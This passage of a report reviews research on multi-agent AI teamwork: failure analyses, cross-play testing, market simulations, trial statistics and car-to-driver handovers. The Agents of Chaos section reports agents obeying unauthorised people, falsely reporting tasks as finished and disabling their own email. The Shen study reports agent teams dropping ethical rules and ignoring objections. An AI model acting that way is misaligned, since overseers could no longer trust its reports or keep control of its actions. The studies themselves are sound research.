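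In an example from the third group, an AG2 team had to find a missing quiz score. The problem listed eight scores, mentioned a ninth that someone had forgotten, and gave the average as 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130 instead of 60. No agent on the team recounted, even though none of the listed scores was above 100. Many of the software teams had agents to check the work, but these often checked only whether the code would compile. One ChatDev chess program passed its review even though it didn't follow the rules of chess.

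### What better roles and workflows achieved

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying models. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agent had agreed. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the superior agent could close a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. ChatDev then succeeded on 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4 per cent), up from 8 (25 per cent). A new workflow raised this to 13 (40.6 per cent). It sent the work back until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review point had been met, with a limit on the number of rounds to prevent endless revision.

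AG2 agents attempted 200 maths problems six times in each arrangement. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent. The prompt told the agents to verify their work and what to return if a problem lacked necessary information, as the ribbon problem did. Splitting the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5 per cent, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. With the newer GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by between four and five percentage points.

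Better rules helped, but most of the ChatDev programs still failed, and the same division of roles helped one model much more than another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models are more capable.

### Tasks that one model can solve alone

A team may fail because the task is too hard for its model, which tells a tester little about coordination. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tried to remove this difficulty by designing 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve when it had all the information. They then gave half the information to each of two copies of the model and let them exchange messages. The loss from working as a pair is

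tax = score alone − score as a pair

Both scores are averages over 50 attempts and range from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a tax of 0.3, which is a third of its solo score. The pair had up to 50 exchanges, and the single model could review and revise its answer once, so that both had a chance to correct mistakes.

Of eleven models from seven providers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest lost about half their score. More capable models lost steadily less, but even the better ones lost something. Every model did worst on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a map when each agent can see only half of it. One agent may count rows from the top and the other from the bottom, so that each describes its half correctly but they use the same coordinates for different squares.

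The failed conversations tended to go wrong at four points. An agent stated a fact that neither side had been given, or didn't ask its partner for information it lacked. The pair then proposed an answer without combining their two halves of the information, and the agent receiving the answer accepted it without working it out again. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each mistake. Together, the four instructions recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, give or take 14 points.

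Leaving out one instruction at a time gave a less obvious result. In the original conversations, failure to combine the two halves was the best single predictor of the loss. But leaving out the instruction to combine them hardly mattered, as the other three still recovered 36 per cent. Without the instruction to rework a partner's answer, the recovery fell to about 10 per cent. The commonest companion of failure was therefore not the most useful thing to repair, at least across the whole set of puzzles. (For puzzles about satisfying constraints, the instruction to ask questions mattered most.)

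A weak partner could also lower a strong model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 without a weaker partner and 0.73 when paired with GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model. The next section covers cross-play, which tests systems with partners that were built separately.

The single model always had an advantage because it could see all the information. The tax is therefore a good measure of how much dividing the information hurts performance, but it doesn't show that dividing it is a mistake. The courier firm, for example, won't give its drivers' schedules to the customer's agent just so the two agents can avoid exchanging messages.

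### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Some teams divide the work, while others debate, with every agent answering the same question, reading the others' answers and revising its own over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates on 7,300 tasks in fields including medicine, finance and coding, using open-weight models. They analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

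Failures to recover from a mistake occurred in 94.9 per cent of these debates, and faulty agreement, such as settling too early, occurred in 83.4 per cent. The first figure is less informative than it sounds, because a debate that ends wrongly is almost by definition one in which nobody corrected the mistake.

When failed debates were compared with 500 successful ones, reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of each group, and 91 per cent of the successful debates contained an error of some kind. The groups differed in how often errors persisted. A wrong reading of the question persisted in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones.

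Agents mostly followed the majority. Across the study, majorities that started with the right answer kept it about nine times in ten, while majorities that started wrong reached it only about a third of the time. When only a minority had the right answer, the group was more than twice as likely to reject that answer as to adopt it. These failures often began in the second round, when agents first saw the others' responses.

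Pitre and colleagues also compared different designs on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that required several facts. Using seven agents instead of three didn't significantly improve results. Arranging agents in a hierarchy stopped some of the switching back and forth between answers but didn't reduce failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. The agents were debating questions with known answers, so the result on roles may not apply to a team that builds software or books deliveries.

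### When a rule does not reach the whole team

A team can also do its job well and still break a rule that each member would follow alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In ten others, the agents wrote consultancy proposals based on cases in which US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law.

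With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics grader was a language model using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so the scores measure how closely the proposals followed that document. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals found a smaller gap in the same direction. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference.

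The transcripts suggest that the rules got lost when a manager agent split the task into pieces, because whatever it left out of the instructions for a piece tended to be dropped. An agent working out financial projections treated its piece as a question about finance and answered it. Agents with a wider view of the task objected by email, but other agents ignored them and later stopped writing to them, so an objection could be lost without anyone overruling it.

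A customer's instruction that nobody may leave her table outside could be lost in the same way. If the courier's planning agent passes only the address and the time to the agent that instructs drivers, the table can end up in the rain even if each agent does its own part correctly. Conformance tests on the separate agents wouldn't reveal this. A tester could instead give one agent a restriction or an objection and check whether it reaches the final instruction. A protocol could help by attaching restrictions to every part of a job and requiring an answer to each objection before the job closes. Adding a reviewer may not be enough. Shen and colleagues found that reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and that simple review steps didn't close the gap.

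With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the remaining task, a news recommendation system, single agents and teams both behaved better, but the gap stayed the same. The GPT models didn't show the general pattern, but that result is hard to interpret because the main grader used another company's rules.

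### An exchange without a stopping rule

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents continuously and had twenty researchers interact with them over two weeks, sometimes trying to make them fail. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines, and they talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service.

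In the eleven main case studies, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers also describe failed attempts to make agents misbehave, such as a request for help faking an email's sender. Because the researchers deliberately looked for failures and the software was unreliable, the cases show that these failures can happen but not how often.

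In one case study of agents caught in a loop, an exchange reportedly went on for at least nine days. Each message in such an exchange can be a reasonable reply to the one before, and without a rule for ending the conversation, an agent that keeps replying is doing what it should.

A one-hour limit would have ended the exchange on the first day, and a 50-message limit would have capped what it could consume. Neither would have completed any work, so the rule should also specify who is told about the unfinished job. Separate software should enforce the limit, because an agent that can edit its own operating instructions, as Shapira and colleagues' agents could, could remove a limit written there. The limit should also apply to the whole job, since agents with both chat and email could switch from one to the other and continue. By default, the agents' software also prompted them every 30 minutes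 to look for things to do, which could restart a conversation that had just reached its limit.

### How small errors add up

Long jobs are fragile even when each part works well. A handoff is a point where one agent passes work or information to another. If a delivery takes 20 handoffs, each handoff succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 100 handoffs, it falls to about 37 per cent. For all 20 handoffs to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

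Errors may well not be independent, because agents built on the same model are likely to misread the same things. Suppose one job in a hundred contains a phrase the model always misunderstands, and nothing else goes wrong. Each handoff is still 99 per cent reliable, but the failures all fall on the same jobs, so 99 per cent of jobs succeed. If instead no two failures fall on the same job, 20 per cent of jobs fail. The true success rate must be between 80 and 99 per cent, so the 82 per cent for independent errors is near the bottom of the range.

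Shared mistakes do much more harm when one agent is supposed to check another. A reviewer that catches nine errors in ten at every handoff would raise the success rate from 82 to about 98 per cent. If the reviewer runs on the same model and misreads the same phrases, it may catch almost none of the errors. Consistent with this, Pitre and colleagues found that in failed debates, teams built on a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover.

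The 99 per cent figure may also be wrong. A tester who measures each handoff separately usually starts from clean information, while the fifteenth handoff in a real job starts from whatever the previous fourteen left behind. In the debates, agents that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely as others at the same stage to ignore a later correction, and 2.8 times as likely to ignore the result from a tool. On the other hand, the simple multiplication treats every mistake as fatal, but agents repair some of them. A tester therefore has to run whole jobs to get a reliable figure.

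### Structure, models or too many agents

Researchers disagree about why teams fail. Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor organisation, noting that a badly organised group of capable people can also fail and that their changes to ChatDev helped without a better model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific team structures to specific forecasting mistakes. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, they abandoned a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents became confident without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. These are individual cases, but the paper argues that designers could predict such failures from the structure alone.

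Others focus on the models' ability to work out what a partner knows and needs. No message format prevented the Navigator from sending its fix in plain English. Cemri and colleagues also accept this point, and doubt that standards such as MCP and A2A will solve the problem, because their agents misunderstood each other even inside a single system. The falling tax in Sun and colleagues' results and the improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 support the same view.

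Figures from Cemri and colleagues suggest that coordination failures depend on both the model and the system's structure. They ran two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and the weaker CodeLlama, in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, for 400 traces in all. With Qwen, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev traces but only 3 MetaGPT traces. With CodeLlama, the counts were 97 and 76. MetaGPT's structure almost eliminated the problem for Qwen but helped CodeLlama much less. Labelling a failure "system design" therefore doesn't show that the design caused it.

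The four instructions in the collaboration tax study are hard to classify as either structure or model ability. For example, "Ask for what you lack" is structure because it is a rule of conversation, but it works only if the model can identify what it lacks.

A third group doubts that many tasks need a team. Five agents working together use far more computation than one agent answering once, so a fairer comparison gives the single agent the same computing budget. If a single agent solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, five independent attempts will include a right answer about 99 per cent of the time, though somebody still has to recognise it. Cemri and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams gained little over single agents or over this kind of repeated sampling. Pitre and colleagues' finding that seven agents did no better than three is also evidence against simply adding agents.

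None of the newer experiments settles this, because none strictly equalised the budgets. Sun and colleagues' single models won with only one revision, but they had all the information. Shen and colleagues' teams beat single agents on business goals, but a consultancy of up to 16 agents can do much more work than one agent. A company deciding how to build its own software should first compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. The customer and the courier firm can't use a single agent, because neither would let the other's agent act for both.

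### When fixed roles and formats do harm

More structure can also make a team worse. Shen and colleagues found that teams running on GPT-5 mini were much less effective than single agents, partly because the model couldn't reliably send emails in the required format. Among 90 teams with different structures, strict hierarchies and teams organised around a central agent scored slightly lower than the others on both business and ethics.

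*MASLab* (2025), which compared many team designs in one codebase, reports an extreme case involving a system called AgentVerse. The system first has a language model recruit a set number of agents and list them in a particular format. With Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors caused 57 per cent of the failures on a set of maths problems and 53 per cent of those on a broad test of knowledge. In those runs the team never produced a final answer, so the results don't show whether it would have solved the problem.

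Procedures can also reduce some kinds of failure while increasing others. MetaGPT gives its agents detailed operating procedures, and with GPT-4o it had at least 60 per cent fewer failures of design and coordination than ChatDev. But it had 1.56 times as many failures of checking, plausibly because ChatDev devotes whole phases to review and testing.

A booking still needs a fixed format. The harm comes mainly from ending the job when a message is badly formatted. MCP's tool execution errors avoid this by letting the agent correct its message and try again. A designer who copies this approach should limit the number of attempts, or two agents may keep correcting each other's formatting for days.

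## Testing AI systems with partners they have not met

Most of the teams in the previous section had a single builder, who chose the agents, wrote their instructions and could correct a misunderstanding on either side. Agents from different companies have no such builder. The easiest way to test an AI system's teamwork is to run it with copies of itself, which are always available, but the copies may do well only because they share a habit that other systems lack.

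### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose four firms each train a delivery robot to get past other robots in narrow corridors, using copies of the same robot as its training partners. Passing on the left or the right works equally well if both robots do the same, so each firm's robots settle on a side by chance. Robots A and B end up passing on the left, and C and D on the right. A meeting scores 1 if the robots get past each other and 0 if they block the corridor.

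Let J(i,j) be the average score when system i takes the first role and system j the second. The scores form a matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal entries and the cross-play score as the mean of all the others. Here self-play is 4/4, or 1, and cross-play is 4/12, or 1/3. The paper treats a large gap between the two scores as evidence that the systems rely on arbitrary conventions.

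Each pair of robots works together either every time or never, so no pair scores the average of 1/3. Someone buying robot A therefore needs to see its row of the matrix as well as the average.

Systems that researchers have trained can show an equally large gap between their scores with familiar partners and with new ones. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect score is 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents by the same method, varying only the random seed and the design of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other training runs.

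To find out why, the researchers tabulated how agents responded to their partner's last move over 1,000 games. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". This is an example of the hidden coupling described in the first section, but here even the builders didn't know about the agreement until they looked for it.

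### Where the unfamiliar partners come from

Testers can keep some partners out of training and use them only in the test. Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with competent teammates it has not met, also uses held-out partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for such research, describes a cycle of generating varied teammates, training an agent to cooperate with them, and testing it with unfamiliar ones.

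Ad hoc teamwork usually gives the newcomer time to learn what its teammates do. Hu and colleagues study zero-shot coordination, in which the agent has a fixed strategy and must succeed at the first meeting. A tester should decide which of these settings matters for the system being tested. For a robot joining a warehouse team, the score after an hour may be the right measure, but two aircraft on a collision course have only one encounter, so the test should measure how they perform in it.

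Held-out partners can still be too similar to the system under test. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots. One bot, trained by ordinary self-play, had averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85 per cent of its games ended early because the team made too many mistakes. The other bot, whose training is described below, averaged 15.75 with people. Each person played only one game with each bot, but the first bot's drop is large enough to show that scores with such similar partners poorly predict scores with people.

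Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen, became another standard test. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained agents to cooperate with a model built from human play. Melting Pot then extended such tests from pairs to populations whose members have partly conflicting interests. It let testers change the rules of a situation and the population of agents in it separately. All three tests were originally for agents trained from scratch on a game, and researchers have since adapted the ideas to language models.

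### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models have an advantage over the Hanabi agents of 2020 because they have all learned from human writing, so they probably share many conventions before they meet. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged around 15 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. A team that mixed two different models scored between the self-play scores of the weaker and the stronger model. This is much better than the 2020 agents' drop from 24 points to 2.5, but the evidence comes from one pair of models.

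In games where the players' interests conflict, a model's behaviour with copies of itself can be a poor guide to its behaviour with other partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The three larger models cooperated every time with copies of themselves and with one another. When they were paired with the smallest model, which tended to betray its partner, both sides ended up betraying each other. This was a sensible response by the larger models, but a tester who had seen them play only against copies of themselves would have expected them to cooperate.

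In a second game, one player wins if the two players' choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Two large models could get very unequal results depending on which model took which role. The advantage usually switched sides when the models reasoned before answering. Testers should therefore also test each pair with the roles swapped, and treat the reasoning setting as part of the system they are testing.

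Self-play can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew their partner was a copy often managed to choose the same action without exchanging messages. But when success required different actions, the open-weight models did worse than a standard game-theory baseline. Similarly, two identical robots at a narrow doorway might each wait for the other, while two different robots would get through.

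An agent that is competent at a task will not necessarily work well with copies of itself either. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of identical agents averaged 6.2 per cent of the available score at the hardest setting of a survival game. Many survived for a long time but made little progress together.

### A contest and a market

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest with 25 teams. The teams wrote the software around a language model, such as its memory and decision procedure, and every entry used the same small model, Gemma 2. The agents had to haggle over fruit, persuade friends to meet at the same pub, or negotiate an alliance between villages. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers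 judged the entries on withheld scenarios and partners.

The organisers tested each agent in two ways. As a resident, copies of the agent made up most of the population and met a minority of strangers, which tested whether their cooperation could survive newcomers who didn't cooperate. As a visitor, the agent joined an established population and had to work out the local customs. For example, a courier's agent could behave well in a market full of its own copies and still disrupt one where couriers normally wait for the customer to name a price.

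The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline, and scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion or following conventions. Several contestants reported much better results in practice than in the final evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores partly reflect the limits of one older model. The drop between practice and evaluation is the more lasting result for testers, because developers will eventually train for any published set of test partners.

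A larger simulation can reveal problems that tests with two agents can't. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay each other. In the medium-sized version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. With an ideal search tool, the best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit.

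But the customers' agents tended to accept whichever offer came first. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time and third offers hardly ever did, an advantage that Bansal and colleagues put at 10 to 30 times. This does the customer no harm if the offers are equally good, but it does when a better one arrives a few seconds later. It also gives businesses a reason to invest in fast replies instead of good food. A test with one buyer and one seller couldn't reveal this, because the buyer would have no competing offers.

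When the agents' search tool returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These percentages may not carry over to a real market, because the data were synthetic, the researchers ran each experiment five times, and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases.

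A protocol could reduce the advantage of speed by making buyers' agents collect offers for a minute before choosing. This change would need its own test, because an agent might instead favour offers in another position in the list. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third of three identical restaurants in 57.1 per cent of searches.

### The same agents under a different protocol

Population tests can also keep the agents the same and change the protocol between them. In *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (2026), Ayush Chopra (not the protocol-language researcher from earlier sections) did this at the MIT Media Lab using a game called Fishbanks. Six fishing companies share an ocean and decide each round how many boats to send out. Human teams have played the game for more than thirty years and typically wipe out the fish within five or six rounds.

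Chopra ran six identical agents for 35 rounds, each trying to catch as many fish as possible. In one version, the agents told each other their decisions and reasons. He calls this version A2A, after the protocol, although A2A also allows other kinds of messages. In the other version, the agents used the Ripple Effect Protocol (REP), which he helped design. Under REP, each agent also sends a "sensitivity", which states how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might say that it would keep its fleet small if others did the same. Software running alongside each agent combines its neighbours' sensitivities into shared values, such as a sustainable quota, which influence the agent's next decision.

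In both versions the agents overfished at first, and the fish population fell from about 2,500 to under 200. After that the results diverged.

| | Decisions and reasons only | With REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish population after the crash | Remained at 29 | Recovered to 701 |
| Fish caught | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Without REP, the agents cut back at different times, and one company could ruin a recovery by sending out extra boats. With REP, they cut back at about the same time, and the fish recovered. The agents then overfished again, and the fish recovered again.

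The result is promising, but it comes from the protocol's designer, who does not report how many times the experiment was repeated. An earlier experiment in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) was less impressive. It ran twelve agents for eight seasons and averaged the results of five trials. REP kept the fish population above a critical level for two seasons longer, but it still collapsed. The agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

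The comparison also changed more than the coordination rules, because the REP agents received information that the others didn't. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when two designs differ in both coordination and information, nobody can tell which difference caused the improvement. A fairer experiment would give both groups the sensitivities and let only one group's software combine them.

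Testing six identical agents together is also a form of self-play. The REP paper assumes that all agents are cooperative and act synchronously. The obvious next test is to add a seventh company that promises restraint but then sends out its whole fleet.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two families of training methods. One trains an agent with a varied population of partners, and the other is meant to keep the agent from adopting arbitrary conventions.

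The main method of the second family is other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 with their own copies. Two agents trained separately will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better by choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

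Other-play finds this solution by changing the training objective to

π* = arg max E<sub>φ</sub>[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In effect, training shuffles one player's labels for the nine equal levers, so an agent gains little from preferring any one of them. The 0.9 lever keeps its label in every shuffle, so the agents learn to choose it.

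In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. The combined training also produced the more successful bot in the trial with people.

Other-play assumes that the designers know which relabellings leave the game unchanged and that the partner has trained in the same way. It can also fail when several rules work equally well. Suppose two vehicles meet on a narrow hill road. "The vehicle going uphill has priority" and "the heavier vehicle has priority" would both work perfectly, and neither is a relabelling of the other, so separately trained agents might adopt different rules. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that, because of such ties, other-play is not the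 best solution to the problem as they formalised it. Adding a tie-breaking step makes it optimal, but they point out that the method was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Agreeing on a method might not be enough if each company programs it differently. Wolski and colleagues tested this by training other-play agents from 22 versions of the code, then discarding the 11 versions whose agents did poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions scored negligibly higher with partners from the same version (4.89) than with partners from another (4.85). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game, one research team and one basic learning algorithm.

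Training with varied partners assumes that the training population includes partners sufficiently like those the agent will eventually meet, but it doesn't require those eventual partners to use any particular method. Hu and colleagues trained a population in Hanabi and didn't get good cross-play. The lever game shows how this can happen, since a population that trains together can settle on the same one of the nine better levers. Training partners are useful only if their conventions differ, and someone has to make sure that they do.

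### Adapting to a partner or publishing the convention

Other-play can't help the delivery robots much, because left and right are interchangeable in a symmetrical corridor. The best that robots trained with it can do is choose a side at random, which works half the time. The firms could instead publish a rule that robots pass on the left. Once C and D follow it, every entry in the matrix is 1. TCAS also uses published rules to coordinate climbs and descents.

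Publishing a convention also makes testing easier, because a tester can check each robot against the rule instead of against every other robot. But a firm can publish only the conventions it knows about, and its partners have to adopt them. One way to look for unknown conventions is to tabulate moves and responses, as Hu and colleagues did for Hanabi. Getting people to adopt a convention is harder, and a visitor in the corridor, for example, won't have read the robots' specification.

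An adaptive robot could watch which side the visitor chooses and move to the other. This requires that the robot have time to learn and that its mistakes do little damage. It can also fail when the visitor adapts too, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt. With adaptive partners, its performance depended on the kind of adaptation the task required, so its general knowledge wasn't enough to ensure coordination.

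Where a mistake could be serious, the best arrangement is probably a published rule plus a limited ability to respond when a partner breaks it. Version 7.1 of TCAS does roughly this by combining fixed coordination rules with extra reversals of its advisories.

### How many trials are enough

If a pairing fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The first section's figure of 300 clean trials for a limit of 1 per cent comes from this formula. Fifty clean trials give a limit of about 6 per cent. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

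The number of trials grows quickly with the number of systems. The totals below are for ten systems and include teams with more than one copy of the same system.

| Combinations to test | Number | Runs at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 55 | 16,500 |
| Every group of three | 220 | 66,000 |
| Every pair that includes one updated system | 10 | 3,000 |
| Every group of three that includes it | 55 | 16,500 |

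These totals assume that it doesn't matter which system takes which role. If it does, as when one system buys and the other sells, there are 100 pairings and 30,000 runs. Even if no pair failed during testing, that wouldn't prove that every pair is safe. If all 55 pairs had a true failure rate of 1 per cent, two or three of them would probably complete 300 runs without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and two pairings that share a system are not independent of each other. In one version of the code that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight agents were noticeably weak. If all eight play each other, those three appear in 18 of the 28 pairings and make the whole version look bad. The researchers therefore used each agent in only one pairing per version when they estimated the uncertainty of their averages.

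Testers learn little about how an agent will work with new partners by running more trials with the same ones. If a courier's agent works perfectly with ten partners chosen at random, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it is compatible with at least 74 per cent of the partners it might meet. Thousands of extra runs with the same ten wouldn't improve this figure. To reach 99 per cent, the agent would have to work with about 300 randomly chosen partners, but most testers use whichever partners they can get.

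A sensible tester therefore starts with a few runs of every pair. Ten runs for each of the 55 pairs add up to only 550, and they will expose any clash of conventions that causes failure every time, as in the corridor. The tester can then use the remaining runs on pairs that will meet often, pairs whose failure would do serious harm, and partners that differ most from those already tested. In the first round, one agent can stand in for another built on the same model, but the last round must test both because their instructions and tools may differ.

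A group of three can also test several pairs at once. Seventeen well-chosen groups include every pair of different systems at least once, which takes 5,100 runs instead of 66,000. However, testing fewer groups may miss a fault that occurs only with one particular set of three, and a third agent may hide a problem between the other two.

Earlier trials don't settle how an updated model will behave with its partners, because they tested the previous version. Even a change of instructions can affect results. Ramesh and colleagues got an average of 14.2 points in two-player Hanabi from DeepSeek R1 with a simple prompt, while an earlier benchmark had reported 6 for the same model. If ten companies each update their agents four times a year, testing every affected pair at 300 runs each would take 120,000 runs a year. Few companies will do that much testing, so a company should at least rerun the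 short first round after every update, repeat the full trials for its most dangerous pairings, and record which version of each partner it tested.

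## Handing control between an AI system and a person

A handover is the transfer of control or responsibility between an AI system and a person. A car hands over control when it prompts the driver to take the wheel, and a software agent hands over a single decision when it requests its user's approval for an action. Two software agents can practise the same booking hundreds of times overnight, but people can't, and they may be reading, asleep or in another room when an AI system needs them.

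### The steps of a handover

A complete handover from system to person has five steps.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system detects that it is reaching its limit | It doesn't notice, so it never asks for help |
| It alerts the person | She misses the alert or takes it for a false alarm |
| She works out what is happening | She acts before she understands the situation |
| She takes control | She brakes or steers too hard, or is out of practice |
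| Both sides confirm who has control | Each relies on the other, or both act at once |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. They get less practice. Automation is also usually meant to free people for other tasks, so their attention is probably elsewhere, and a clearer display helps only once they look at it.

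A driver can be physically ready to take control before she is mentally ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. The paper therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

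The last step can fail through mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about what the system is doing. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the driver assistance that UN Regulation 171 covers performs only part of the driving, so the driver still has to watch the road. An automated lane keeping system drives instead of her. If one car offers both, perhaps through similar buttons and symbols, a driver may turn on the first, believe she has turned on the second, and start reading when she still needs to watch the road.

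Pilots avoid confusion about who is in control by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the other pilot to confirm it. A car can do something similar by showing each mode differently and releasing control only after a deliberate action by the driver, which should not include a knee brushing the wheel.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency says such a system is in primary control of the car on motorway-type roads. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Its 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes.

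The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. When the system issues one, it must suspend any built-in display that the driver was using for something else, so that the display doesn't distract her from the alert. A book or a phone still can. The driver may override the system at any time. If she doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

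A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it holds that speed for ten seconds while waiting for an unresponsive driver, then brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop, which makes over half a kilometre in total. The car can allow for that distance before a motorway exit that is on the map, but if a lorry has just overturned around a bend, the car has to be able to brake without waiting for the driver.

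Under the regulation, the car keeps driving during those ten seconds. In a typical simulator study, the "time budget" is the time until the car reaches the hazard at its present speed, so a ten-second budget is less forgiving than ten seconds under the regulation.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would stop Regulation 157 from applying to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules. A tester therefore needs to find out which regulation covers the car.

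### How long drivers take, and how well they do it

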